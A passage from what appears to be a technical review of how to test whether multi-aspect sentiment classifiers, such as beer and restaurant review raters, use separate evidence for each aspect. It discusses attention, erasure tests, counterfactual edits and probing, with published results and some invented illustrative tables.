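Published comparisons of this kind on multi-aspect classifiers appear rare. In the closest experiment, described earlier, Antognini and colleagues gave each aspect its own attention mechanism and found that only about half of the words selected for smell were in sentences about smell. In one review they print, the highlighted aspect changes from word to word 56 times with these attention mechanisms and three times with their own masker.

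They also measured the coherence of each aspect's top words by how often the words occur together. On beer reviews, ordinary attention scored 0.252 and sparse attention 0.150, although sparse attention had been much more precise. An aspect's top words can therefore look coherent to a reader even when many come from the wrong part of the review.

Antognini and colleagues did not report whether erasing these words changed the predictions. If attention is a poor guide to what the classifier uses, attention on sentences about other aspects doesn't prove that the classifier relies on them.

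### The dispute over attention

Jain and Wallace argued that attention weights are generally a poor guide to which words matter to a classifier. They trained Bi-LSTM classifiers with attention and compared how words ranked by attention, by gradient, and by the effect of erasing them one at a time. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. On IMDb film reviews, the average τ was 0.37 between attention and gradients and about 0.3 between attention and erasure. A τ of 0.37 means the two rankings put only about two thirds of word pairs in the same order. The gradient and erasure rankings agreed better with each other than either did with attention.

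The recurrent encoder seems largely responsible. In a simpler network that processes each word separately before averaging, the τ between attention and gradients on the same reviews was about 0.65.

Jain and Wallace also changed the attention weights of trained classifiers and kept everything else fixed. In a negative film review, the original weights emphasized "waste". They found other weights that emphasized "was" and produced essentially the same prediction. They argue that if attention weights explain a prediction, these two sets give incompatible explanations for the same one.

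Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept the finding about correlations but reject the argument from altered weights. The network learned its attention together with its other layers, so it would not have produced the weights that someone else inserts for one review. A prediction can also have more than one valid explanation, especially when the network reduces more than a hundred words to a single number.

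In one of the other tests they propose, they fix all the attention weights to be equal and retrain the classifier. Its F1 score fell only from 0.902 to 0.879 on IMDb and hardly changed on two collections of news articles. They say the weights can't explain much where the classifier works just as well without learned attention.

Antognini and colleagues' results allow a similar check for aspects. On beer reviews, a network with one attention mechanism shared by all aspects had an F1 of 78.0, and a network with separate encoders and attention for each aspect had 78.5. On hotel reviews, they scored 88.2 and 90.2. Separate attention was almost unnecessary for predicting the beer ratings, so training did little to push it toward the right sentences.

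In another test, Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that a trained LSTM's attention weights contained information about which words matter for the task. They used these weights in a simple network that processes each word without its context. On IMDb, this network reached an F1 of 0.905, compared with 0.888 when it learned its own weights and 0.863 with equal weights. It scored only 0.700 with weights from a network trained to make similar predictions with different attention. These results don't show that the LSTM used each word in proportion to its weight.

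They also retrained the same classifier from eight random starting points to see how much attention varies by chance. A comparison between aspects needs a similar baseline. If the smell rankings from two of these training runs differ as much as the smell and taste rankings from a single run, the difference between aspects may be due to chance.

*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) questions why anyone should use attention to find which words matter, when gradients and similar methods exist for that purpose. Later tests on transformers also favor other methods. *Contrast-CAT* (2025) deletes words in order of importance and measures how much the prediction worsens. On Yelp reviews, raw attention scored 0.164 and the paper's own method scored 0.684. Developers' tests tend to favor their own methods, but four of the five methods compared with the paper's method also beat another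 attention-based score on those reviews.

Three of those methods scored more than twice as high as raw attention.

### Erased texts are unlike real ones

A classifier trained on complete reviews may react unpredictably when words are erased, so a change in its prediction may reflect the strangeness of the text rather than the importance of the missing word. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, argue that the random values that training started from can then influence the explanation. They propose a small change to the training process and compare five ways of removing words, some of which produce stranger texts than others.

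Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, object to replacing a word's vector with zeros. They instead average the prediction over possible replacement words, weighted by how likely each one is. This keeps the text natural, but it could hide evidence when aspects are correlated. If a review praises everything about a beer, the likely replacements for "lovely" in the sentence about smell are also words of praise. The prediction then hardly changes, and "lovely" looks unimportant.

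A softer form of erasure removes only part of each word's vector. *When Explainability Meets Privacy* (2025) uses a version that randomly sets some of the vector's numbers to zero, with a probability that depends on the word's importance score. Researchers are still working on the bias that erasing words can introduce, as in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026).

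For multi-aspect reviews, erasing whole sentences may be safer than erasing single words. Many real reviews don't mention every aspect, so a beer review without its sentence about smell is still fairly ordinary.

### Backup evidence

Erasure can also miss evidence when other evidence can replace it. Li and colleagues found that in classifiers using one common set of word vectors, a single number out of the 50 in each vector dominated almost every task. When they removed it and retrained, another number became dominant. When they removed both, the classifiers did about as well as before. For example, accuracy at identifying parts of speech was 91.2% with all the numbers and 91.4% without those two.

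In a multi-aspect classifier, the taste sentence may still support the smell prediction after we erase the smell sentence. Suppose that each sentence adds 3 to the input of σ in the smell output, and the rest of the review adds 0. The prediction is 0.998 for the full review and 0.953 if we erase either sentence. Each erasure lowers it by only about 0.045, so the smell output appears to depend on neither sentence. Erasing both lowers it to 0.5. Detecting this requires comparing four versions of the review: complete, without smell, without taste, and without both. Li and colleagues' policy can also find such combinations, since it erases words in groups.

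### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

DeYoung and colleagues turned erasure into two standard tests of an explanation. Let m(x) be the probability that the classifier gives to its predicted label for text x, and let r be the words that the explanation selects. Then

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

A good explanation has high comprehensiveness, because removing the selected words weakens the prediction, and, despite the name, low sufficiency, because those words alone give nearly the same prediction. For methods that score every word, DeYoung and colleagues average the results over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words.

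Faithful explanations show what the classifier relied on, whereas plausible ones are those people find convincing. The table shows results for a film-review classifier based on BERT. LIME erases words at random many times and fits a simple model to the resulting predictions. Agreement measures how highly each method ranks the words that people marked.

| Method | Agreement with people | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
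|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradient | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random scores | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

Attention's word choices matched people's most closely, but LIME did best on both tests of faithfulness. So if a method highlights the smell sentence for the smell rating, this may show only that the method is plausible, not that the classifier relied on that sentence. LIME did best partly because it chooses words by erasing text, and the tests also erase text.

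The tests are less informative for weak classifiers. On medical articles, where the classifier had an F1 of only 0.429, comprehensiveness ranged from −0.002 to 0.046 across all methods, including random scores. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) calls the use of these tests on poorly performing models under-researched. This is also a reason for caution about Li and colleagues' hotel classifiers.

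Researchers still use both tests. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) applies them to legal texts, and *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) applies them to language models after removing some of their attention layers. But *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that the field uses several measures of faithfulness that aren't equivalent.

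Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank the same two explanations in opposite order. Both can also disagree with a third test, infidelity, which compares the changes that the word scores predict with the actual changes. They argue that each test checks a different claim about the classifier, so researchers have to justify their choice of test by what the explanation is for.

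Correlated aspects could easily produce such a disagreement. For example, if a classifier gives a 90% probability that a beer's smell rating is positive, one explanation might select the whole smell sentence, while another might select a word of praise from the smell sentence and one from the taste sentence.

| Invented example | Selected words alone | Without the selected words | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
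|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smell sentence | 88% | 85% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| One word from each sentence | 70% | 50% | 0.20 | 0.40 |

The smell sentence does better on sufficiency because it supports the prediction by itself, but the mixed selection does better on comprehensiveness because erasing it also removes the taste evidence that the classifier could otherwise use. Someone who reported only sufficiency would conclude that the smell rating depends on the smell sentence and miss the role of taste.

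An explanation may pass both tests even if the classifier has not learned separate evidence for each aspect. If the smell output follows the review's general tone, a faithful explanation of that output should select praise and complaints from the whole review, and it would rightly score well.

A small change makes the erasure test bear on the classifier itself. Instead of erasing the words that an explanation selects, erase the sentences that people labeled as being about aspect j, and record the change in the prediction for every aspect k:

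D_{jk} = m_k(x) − m_k(x without the sentences about j)

Here m_k can be the predicted rating for aspect k. If the classifier uses distinct evidence that matches the intended aspects, the changes should be large when j = k and close to zero otherwise. The 994 annotated beer reviews have the necessary labels.

The result of an erasure test depends on which reviews are used, as the earlier example of the tone classifier shows. In the review with the wet-cardboard smell, erasing the smell sentence raises the classifier's ratings for look, smell and taste from three stars to four. In the original version, where every aspect deserves four stars, erasing the smell sentence changes nothing, because the remaining sentences have the same average. A test that used only reviews like the original would therefore find no cross-aspect reliance, even though the classifier rates every aspect by the average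 of all the sentences.

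## Changing what a review says about one aspect

Erasing the smell sentence from a review that praises every aspect leaves the tone classifier's ratings unchanged, but rewriting that sentence as a complaint lowers all of them. After a counterfactual edit like this, a classifier that uses separate evidence for each aspect should change only the rating for the edited aspect. Rewriting a sentence also leaves the review complete, so the ratings are less likely to change because of missing words.

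### Sensitivity and stability

Two scores summarize the results. Target sensitivity is the share of edits after which the classifier correctly changes its prediction for the edited aspect. Non-target stability is the share of its predictions for the other aspects that stay the same. The table uses invented numbers to show how often each predicted label changes when an edit reverses the opinion about one aspect.

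| Aspect edited | Look prediction changes (%) | Smell prediction changes (%) | Taste prediction changes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look | **82** | 9 | 11 |
| Smell | 8 | **71** | 30 |
| Taste | 12 | 38 | **85** |

The target sensitivity is 79%, the average of the bold figures. The other six figures average 18%, so the non-target stability is 82%. Edits to smell or taste change the prediction for the other 34% of the time, compared with only 10% for pairs that involve look. When aspects are correlated, the full table is more useful than the two scores because it shows which aspects affect each other.

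Neither score means much by itself. A program that gives every beer four stars has perfect stability and no sensitivity. Suppose we take the invented review in which every aspect deserves four stars and edit one aspect at a time so that it deserves two. The tone classifier lowers all three ratings each time, so its sensitivity is 100% and its stability 0%. The shifted classifier always changes the rating of one unedited aspect instead of the edited one, so its sensitivity is 0% and its stability 50%.

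The scores can also miss reliance too weak to change a label. In the earlier two-signal model, with weights of 0.594 for smell and 0.172 for taste, the smell prediction is 0.77 if both signals are +1. Changing the taste signal to −1 lowers it to 0.42, still above average, so the label stays positive. The label therefore counts as perfectly stable, although the taste edit has 29% of the effect that the same edit to the smell signal would have. If the praise for the smell were fainter, at +0.2, the taste edit would flip the label. A better test would record how far each predicted rating moves and include reviews with lukewarm opinions.

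### Three edits and nine models

The best-known test of this kind, from *Tasty Burgers, Soggy Fries* (Xing, Jin and colleagues, 2020), uses single sentences. The models receive a sentence and a term in it, such as "burgers", and classify the opinion about that term as positive, negative or neutral. The researchers started from the standard laptop and restaurant test sets from the SemEval 2014 workshop. In about four fifths of the test cases, the sentence expresses the same sentiment about every aspect, so a model could ignore the term and still do well. In 122 restaurant cases, the sentiment about the term differs from the sentiment about every other aspect. The best model's accuracy was 63.9% on those cases, compared with 86.7% on the whole test set.

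Xing and colleagues wrote a program that edits each sentence in up to three ways. For the sentence "Tasty burgers, and crispy fries" with burgers as the target, the results are:

- **Target reversed:** "Terrible burgers, but crispy fries." The correct answer becomes negative.
- **Others reversed:** "Tasty burgers, but soggy fries." The correct answer stays positive.
- **Opposite opinions added:** "Tasty burgers, crispy fries, but poorest service ever!" The correct answer again stays positive.

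To reverse an opinion, the program looks for an antonym with the same part of speech, or inserts "not" if it finds none. It then adjusts the conjunctions. In the second edit, it also strengthens any opinions that already oppose the target's. In the third, it adds one to three opinions from other sentences in the collection.

Two native speakers checked every case. They accepted just over 92% of the sentences as fluent, and judged that 93.9% of the laptop cases and 95.2% of the restaurant cases had the intended sentiments. Annotators then corrected the rejected cases, so these rates should be higher in the final test set. It has 1,877 laptop cases and 3,530 restaurant cases, about three times as many as the originals.

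The table shows the restaurant results. The program couldn't apply every edit to every sentence, so each drop is measured only against the originals of the sentences that received that edit.

| Model | Original accuracy (%) | Drop, target reversed (points) | Drop, others reversed (points) | Drop, opposite opinions added (points) | All versions correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemNet | 75.2 | 53.2 | 10.8 | 14.5 | 21.5 |
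| GatedCNN | 77.0 | 61.9 | 15.1 | 22.1 | 13.1 |
| AttLSTM | 76.0 | 54.0 | 25.0 | 23.7 | 14.6 |
| TD-LSTM | 78.1 | 50.4 | 12.8 | 7.9 | 30.2 |
| GCN | 77.9 | 51.2 | 9.0 | 12.9 | 24.7 |
| BERT-Sent (not told the aspect) | 80.6 | 44.8 | 32.7 | 49.7 | 10.9 |
| CapsBERT | 83.5 | 17.6 | 16.4 | 5.6 | 55.4 |
| BERT | 83.0 | 27.1 | 8.1 | 3.8 | 54.8 |
| BERT-PT (further trained on reviews) | 86.7 | 19.4 | 10.8 | 6.4 | 59.3 |
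| **Average** | **79.8** | **42.2** | **15.6** | **16.3** | **31.6** |
| **Average, laptops** | **71.6** | **34.4** | **17.3** | **18.2** | **25.2** |

The last column counts a case as correct only if the model classifies the original and all its edited versions correctly. This score would fall even if the edits were no harder than the originals. A model that is right 80% of the time on each of four versions, with independent errors, gets all four right only 41% of the time. The paper's headline drop of 69.73 points is the difference between ordinary accuracy and this score for BERT-Sent, a baseline that Xing and colleagues deliberately didn't give the aspect to rate. Among the restaurant models that received the aspect, the largest such drop was 63.84 points, for GatedCNN.

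Reversing the sentiment toward the target aspect caused the largest average drop in accuracy, but confusion between aspects can't be the only reason. The five models without BERT classified only 23% to 36% of these reversed sentences correctly, compared with 44.8% for BERT-Sent, which isn't given the target. Those five models probably also misclassified many of the new phrases, such as those with an added "not".

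Edits that leave the target's own words alone show more clearly whether a model relies on other aspects. After the program added opposite opinions, BERT-Sent was right 30.9% of the time and BERT 79.2%. Xing and colleagues also combined the second and third edits, so that every other opinion opposed the target's. BERT-Sent's accuracy fell from 89.9% to 11.9%, and BERT's fell from 91.4% to 76.6%. BERT therefore based most of its answers on what the sentence said about the target, but other aspects still changed a substantial minority of them.

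Training on edited sentences raised the share of restaurant cases in which BERT got all versions right from 54.8% to 74.8%. But BERT-Sent, which isn't given the target, also improved, from 10.9% to 45.8%. It may have become better at reading negations or learned that opinions added at the end are never about the target. Part of BERT's gain could have the same causes. Training on MAMS, a collection of real restaurant sentences that each express different sentiments about at least two aspects, gave BERT a smaller but more convincing gain, to 62.8%. BERT-Sent reached only 13.0% with the same training, so BERT's improvement probably came from using the aspect better.

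### From an aspect as input to an aspect as output

The other eight models receive the aspect along with the sentence, so they can process the same sentence differently for burgers and for fries. A shared encoder produces the same vector for every aspect, so it might do worse than the models in the table, but Xing and colleagues' results don't show by how much. The results are more relevant to designs that also take the aspect as an input, such as Yin and colleagues'.

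The labels also differ. A SemEval label describes what the sentence says about the burgers, so reversing that opinion reverses the correct label. A beer rating comes from someone who drank the beer, and we can't ask what rating they would have given if they had written a different sentence. Beer reviews are also longer, averaging 145 words compared with 19 for the restaurant sentences, so reversing an opinion may require changes in several places.

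The test is easy to use on a classifier with one output per aspect, because the classifier predicts all the ratings at once and each edited review therefore produces a full row of the table. Reversing all the other aspects together is also worth copying, since the review's general tone then points to the wrong answer for the target aspect.

### Edits that a program writes and checks

Replacing single words often produces contradictions. For example, if a review calls a laptop's trackpad "nice and smooth", changing one word gives "poor and smooth", which is no longer a clear opinion. *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (Rafiuddin, Pavuluri and Sen, 2026) rewrites whole phrases instead and discards failed rewrites.

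Their program first finds the phrase that expresses the opinion about the target. To do this, it scores each word by how close it is to the aspect term and how the two are connected grammatically, and it can add an attribution score. A text generator then rewrites only that phrase or clause, for example changing "the battery lasts all day" to "the battery drains quickly", and another step repairs the grammar.

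For the candidate to pass, a classifier must predict the new sentiment for the target aspect and the original sentiment for every other aspect. The sentence must also stay close to the original in wording and meaning, read fluently and avoid contradictions. To detect changes in meaning outside the edited phrase, the program compares graphs showing how the people and things in each sentence are related.

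About 69% of the candidates passed. Removing the check on the other aspects reduced the share of accepted edits that preserved those aspects' sentiments from 91.1% to 69.6%, and slightly increased the share that changed the target's sentiment, from 92.4% to 94.1%.

Rafiuddin and colleagues used the accepted edits to test four models, all of which again classify the opinion about a given aspect:

| Model | Accuracy on original test (%) | Target sensitivity (%) | Non-target stability (%) |
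|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 82.6 | 61.3 | 78.4 |
| RoBERTa | 85.4 | 66.8 | 81.7 |
| T5 | 84.1 | 70.5 | 79.2 |
| DeBERTa | 87.2 | 72.1 | 83.5 |

Target sensitivity was lower than non-target stability for every model, by between 8.7 and 17.1 points. Rafiuddin and colleagues conclude that the models preserve predictions for unchanged aspects better than they respond to the edit. That is true of the scores, but it doesn't mean that cross-aspect reliance is the smaller problem, because reliance on the general tone can produce low sensitivity and high stability. For example, if three stars or more counts as positive and one of three four-star aspects drops to two stars, the average is 3.3, so the tone classifier still labels all three aspects positive. It then has a stability of 100% and a sensitivity of 0%, even though it uses the same evidence for every aspect.

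The scores also depend on the classifier that checked the edits, which the paper doesn't name. It probably wasn't one of the four tested models. If it were, that model should have changed its prediction on practically every accepted edit, as long as acceptance requires a probability above 50%, but the highest sensitivity was 72.1%. The checker might still share a pretrained network or training data with one of the models, in which case both would probably misclassify some of the same phrases. The filter would then remove edits that the related model is likely to get wrong, which would inflate both of that model's scores. This makes the ranking of the models less reliable than the finding that all four often fail.

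Faulty edits have the opposite effect, because a model loses points when it correctly predicts that the sentiment hasn't changed. If the 92.4% figure for accepted edits is right, a perfect model would have a sensitivity of only about 92%, and DeBERTa falls about 20 points short of that. This estimate is rough because the 92.4% comes from automatic predictions and the paper reports no human check of the edits.

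### Measuring the size of an effect

Abraham, D'Oosterlink and colleagues (2022) built *CEBaB* from restaurant reviews on the booking website OpenTable. They asked workers to edit reviews so that the comments on one aspect (food, service, ambiance or noise) became positive, became negative or were removed. This expanded 2,299 original reviews to 15,089 texts. Five workers labeled each text for every aspect, and five gave it an overall rating from one to five stars. In 99% of the edits, the majority label for the edited aspect matched the instruction.

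Two versions of a review form an edit pair if they differ only in their majority label for one aspect. If x is one version and x′ the other, the effect of the change on a classifier N is

effect = N(x′) − N(x)

where N gives a probability for each star rating. Averaging over many pairs gives the typical effect of an aspect. Abraham and colleagues compared the average effects on BERT's predicted star rating with those on the overall ratings that people gave the same kinds of texts:

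| Aspect changed from negative to positive | Change in people's overall rating (stars) | Change in BERT's overall rating (stars) |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

Abraham and colleagues describe the two sets of effects as well aligned. The aspects rank in the same order in both, and the figures for food and noise are close, but the effects on BERT were about 45% larger than those on people for service and 37% larger for ambiance. BERT may be partly using service and ambiance as signs of other qualities that accompany them in the training reviews. Differences between the sets of reviews behind the two columns may also contribute.

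The edits also provide a check on methods that claim to explain a classifier. Each method estimates the effect without seeing the edited review, and the error is the distance between its estimate and the measured effect. An error in direction of 0 means that the method predicted correctly which star ratings become more or less likely, and 1 means no relation. These are the results for BERT with five possible ratings:

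| Method | Error in direction | Error in size | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare with a similar real review | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.81 |
| S-Learner (predict the output from aspect labels) | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| INLP (remove the aspect from the hidden vector) | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| CONEXP (average difference between groups of reviews) | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| CausaLM (retrain the network to ignore the aspect) | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
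| TCAV (sensitivity to a direction in the hidden vector) | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| ConceptSHAP (share the prediction among aspects) | 1.11 | 0.56 | 1.25 |
| Random guess | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.94 |

The first method, a simple baseline, finds another original review with the aspect labels that the edited review would have, and compares the classifier's predictions for the two originals. No method clearly beat it overall. Even the lowest combined error, 0.74, is only about a fifth below that of a random guess. If someone can edit the reviews, measuring the effect is therefore much safer than trusting one of these estimates. Otherwise, comparing similar real reviews is a reasonable substitute.

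These experiments use a classifier that predicts only the overall rating, for which all four aspects are legitimate evidence. They therefore measure how much each aspect affects that prediction, not whether predictions for different aspects use separate evidence. CEBaB could be used to test for separate evidence, because it contains 3,841 edit pairs in which one aspect changes between negative and positive while the majority labels for the others stay the same. Running a classifier that predicts all four aspects on both versions of each pair would show how editing each aspect changes each prediction.

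### Texts generated from a causal model

*Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (2022) takes its counterfactuals either from CEBaB's human edits or from real reviews with the desired combination of aspect labels. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) uses a second language model to edit one concept at a time in questions rather than reviews, and tests whether a language model's explanation mentions the concepts that affected its answer. On one medical question, two models' explanations often omitted the patient's mental status on arrival, although changing it had a relatively large effect on their answers.

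Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, object that human edits only approximate the text that would have existed if the facts had been different. They instead generate texts using equations that describe how at least eight concepts affect one another. The texts are personal statements by job applicants, descriptions of symptoms and interviews with nurses. The language model GPT-4o writes each text from the concept values, a description of the author and a template. To create a counterfactual, they change one concept, recalculate every concept that depends on it, and have GPT-4o write the text again with the same author description and template.

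On CEBaB, having a language model write the counterfactuals had worked better than matching, which finds similar texts. On this benchmark's generated texts, the best matching method did better, with an average error of 0.34 compared with 0.55 for the language model. Toker and colleagues suggest that language models did well on CEBaB because they edit short reviews much as people do, so a test based on human edits partly measures how well a method imitates human editing.

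They also compared classifiers with the equations. After training on the generated personal statements, DeBERTa responded more strongly to the applicant's race than it should have according to the equations (0.72 against 0.64) and less strongly to age (0.61 against 0.91). So a classifier can rely too much on one concept and too little on a related one, even when the training texts come from a known process.

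But recalculating the dependent concepts makes the method unsuitable for testing whether aspects are separate. In the job applications, changing the applicant's gender can also change their education and work experience. A comparable edit to a beer review might worsen the taste, then the reviewer's mood, and then the comment on the smell, so a lower smell rating would be correct. To test whether the smell prediction uses the taste comment, we have to hold the smell comment fixed, as CEBaB's editors tried to do.

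### When an edit changes more than the aspect

Human editors don't always manage this either. In one of CEBaB's edit pairs, one version reads "We hated our afternoon at Shorebreak!" and the other "We loved our afternoon at Shorebreak!" The first has a majority label of negative ambiance, and the second has no clear opinion about ambiance. The overall rating rises from one star to five, and the calculation attributes the whole difference to ambiance, although the edit changed the reviewer's opinion of the entire visit.

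Many edits also change much of the text. Abraham and colleagues measured the difference between each edited review and its original as a share of the longer one's characters, and found peaks in the distribution at about 28% and 77%. Edits can also change the length. Removing an opinion usually shortens a review, and Xing and colleagues' third edit always lengthens the sentence. If a classifier associates long reviews with a certain rating, the change in length alone could change its predictions.

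Control edits can measure this effect. They rewrite the smell sentence at the same length as the reversed version but keep the original opinion. If the taste prediction changes in 6% of reviews after these rewrites and in 15% after real reversals, the wording alone could account for about 6 points, leaving 9 for the changed opinion about smell. The control should not restore the review's overall tone, because a taste prediction that falls with the tone is the cross-aspect reliance that the test is meant to detect.

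A different objection is that some change in the other ratings may be correct. If reviewers show a halo effect, the taste of a beer affects the smell rating they give. In the earlier illustration, the smell rating was 1.2 times the smell quality plus 0.2 times the taste quality. If a classifier predicted these ratings perfectly, a change in taste quality would shift its predicted smell rating one sixth as much as an equal change in smell quality. Its predictions would be less accurate if the smell rating stayed the same when taste changed.

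If the classifier is meant to predict the reviewer's stars, its response to an edit should be judged against how people respond to the same edit. If a complaint about taste lowers human raters' smell scores by 0.1 stars on average and the classifier's by 0.4, the halo effect in the human scores accounts for only a quarter of the classifier's response.

CEBaB's edit pairs can't provide that comparison, because they exclude any edit that changed the raters' majority label for another aspect. But Abraham and colleagues published the individual labels, so researchers could restore those edits and estimate how common they are. Even then, the raters only read the reviews, so their halo effect may differ from that of the diners.

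A change in the smell prediction after a taste edit is also reasonable when the review says nothing about smell. The same change is much harder to justify if the review describes the smell clearly. Researchers should therefore calculate stability separately for these two kinds of review.

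## Reading aspects from hidden layers

Editing a text shows how a classifier's ratings respond, but not whether the network represents the aspects separately in its hidden layers. To study that, researchers train small classifiers, called probes, on the finished network's hidden vectors.

To probe a beer classifier for smell, a researcher runs several thousand reviews through it without changing its weights and records the vector h for each review. A linear probe then learns to predict whether the smell rating is positive from a weighted sum of the numbers in h:

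p = σ(u · h + c)

Training adjusts only the weights u and the constant c. The researcher then measures the probe's accuracy on new reviews and compares it with a baseline. If 80% of beers have a positive smell rating, a probe can reach 80% by always predicting "positive", so 85% would be a modest result. Accuracy well above the baseline shows that h contains information about the smell rating in a form that a weighted sum can extract. Low accuracy doesn't prove that the information is missing, because a more complex probe might extract it.

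In the shared-encoder design, the smell output uses the same formula, so probing h for the smell rating reveals little more than the classifier's accuracy. A test of separate evidence needs features specific to one aspect, such as the vector from that aspect's own encoder or the number w_k · h that determines its output.

### Testing every aspect's features on every rating

A probe might predict the smell rating well from the smell features even if those features encode only the general tone of the review, so we also need to know how well they predict the other ratings. With four aspects, this gives a grid of 16 scores, where the diagonal shows how well each aspect's features predict that aspect's own rating.

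Correlated ratings raise the off-diagonal scores even if the features are completely separate. Suppose the smell feature is 1 when the smell rating is positive and 0 otherwise. If half the reviews are positive for each aspect and the smell and taste labels have a correlation of 0.635, they agree in (1 + 0.635)/2, or about 82%, of reviews. A probe can therefore predict taste from the smell feature alone with 82% accuracy. If the feature matched the smell rating only 90% of the time, with random errors, it would still predict taste with 75% accuracy.

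The baseline for an off-diagonal score is therefore not 50%. One solution is to compare the score with how well the true smell ratings predict taste. Another is to test the probe on reviews in which the two ratings disagree. On those reviews, a probe that predicted taste from a feature encoding only smell would always be wrong, while one that relied on the general tone would be right about half the time.

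### A separate representation for each aspect

Jain, Banner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Disentangled Representations of Texts with Application to Biomedical Abstracts*, measured such a grid on beer reviews. They trained one encoder per aspect, although the encoders shared their word vectors and first layer. The training data were sets of three reviews. For smell, reviews d and s had the same sentiment about smell, and review o had the opposite one. The smell encoder turned each review into a vector and tried to minimize

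max(0, 1 − sim(d, s) + sim(d, o))

where sim is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction. The loss disappears once d is more similar to s than to o by at least 1.

Jain and colleagues compared the vectors directly instead of training probes. Their AUC score is the probability that a review is closer to another review with the same sentiment about an aspect than to one with the opposite sentiment. Chance is 0.5. The table has a column for each encoder and a row for each aspect used to judge it.

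| Aspect judged | Look encoder | Smell encoder | Palate encoder | Taste encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look | **0.92** | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Smell | 0.89 | **0.93** | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Palate | 0.88 | 0.91 | **0.94** | 0.95 |
| Taste | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.95 | **0.96** |

If the encoders were specific to their aspects, each row should have its highest score on the diagonal. For smell and palate, however, the taste encoder did slightly better than those aspects' own encoders. Jain and colleagues attribute the high scores off the diagonal to the correlated ratings.

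They therefore repeated the test for each pair of aspects, using only reviews where the two aspects have different sentiments. Each cell gives the score of the column's encoder on the row's aspect, followed by the score of that aspect's own encoder.

| Aspect judged | Look encoder | Smell encoder | Palate encoder | Taste encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look | n/a | 0.33 / 0.69 | 0.32 / 0.70 | 0.23 / 0.80 |
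| Smell | 0.42 / 0.60 | n/a | 0.46 / 0.54 | 0.35 / 0.66 |
| Palate | 0.40 / 0.63 | 0.41 / 0.59 | n/a | 0.33 / 0.67 |
| Taste | 0.38 / 0.65 | 0.41 / 0.60 | 0.49 / 0.52 | n/a |

The aspect's own encoder scored higher in every case, averaging 0.64 against 0.38, so the encoders did learn something specific. But on ordinary reviews they averaged 0.94 on their own aspects, so much of that success came from the general tone. Palate and taste were the hardest to separate. When the two disagreed, the taste encoder scored barely above chance on taste.

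The scores below 0.5 probably arise because the comparisons include ordinary reviews as well as the selected subset. If all the compared reviews came from the subset, any two that agreed about smell would also agree about look, and a good look encoder would score well on smell. With ordinary reviews included, a look encoder places a review that praises the look and criticizes the smell near other reviews that praise the look, most of which also praise the smell. An encoder specific to look should therefore score low on smell.

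The words that most activated each encoder also suggest a mixture. The list for smell includes "cardboard" and "skunky", while the list for taste includes "amazingly", "highly", "recommended" and "wow".

Jain and colleagues then applied the method to hotel and restaurant reviews, using type of business and overall sentiment as the two "aspects", which were unrelated in the data. The business-type encoder scored 0.988 on business type and 0.512 on sentiment, while the sentiment encoder scored 0.917 on sentiment and 0.510 on business type. The method can therefore produce nearly separate representations when the labels are unrelated. This task was also easier than separating smell from taste, because people describe hotels and restaurants in different words but praise smell and taste in similar ones.

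### Control tasks

A powerful probe can learn an association that the network never represented. A control task measures this by replacing the real labels with arbitrary ones. When probing individual words, for example, a researcher could assign each word in the vocabulary a random category that stays the same wherever the word appears. A probe can predict these categories only by memorizing them. If it scores 82% on the real labels and 78% on the random ones, its accuracy is weak evidence that the network represents the real labels. A probe that scores 79% and 52% provides better evidence, even though its accuracy on the real labels is lower.

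*Explaining a Deep Neural Model with Hierarchical Attention for Aspect-Based Sentiment Classification* (Geed, Frasincar and Truşcǎ, 2022) probed five layers of a network that classifies the opinion about a given term in a sentence. The first layer consists of BERT's word vectors, the second is a recurrent layer, and the other three weight the words by attention.

They trained probes to predict four properties of individual words: which aspect the word refers to, whether it is grammatically linked to the target term, whether it is positive or negative, and its sentiment if it is linked to the target. The table shows F1 scores, weighted by how common each label is.

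| Layer | Aspect of the word (%) | Link to the target (%) | Sentiment of the word (%) | Sentiment if linked to the target (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT word vectors | 61.9 | 78.0 | 80.8 | 85.3 |
| Recurrent layer | 62.0 | 84.0 | 73.7 | 87.2 |
| First attention layer | 60.4 | 82.8 | 73.0 | 85.6 |
| Second attention layer | 59.7 | 83.5 | 70.3 | 85.1 |
| Third attention layer | 58.2 | 82.6 | 72.0 | 85.6 |

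Information about the link to the target increases at the recurrent layer and then stays roughly constant, while information about which aspect a word refers to slowly declines. Geed and colleagues conclude that the task doesn't require the aspect information. This is plausible because the network receives the target term as an input and doesn't have to output an aspect. A beer classifier with one output per aspect has to assign opinions to aspects itself, so its layers could show a different pattern.

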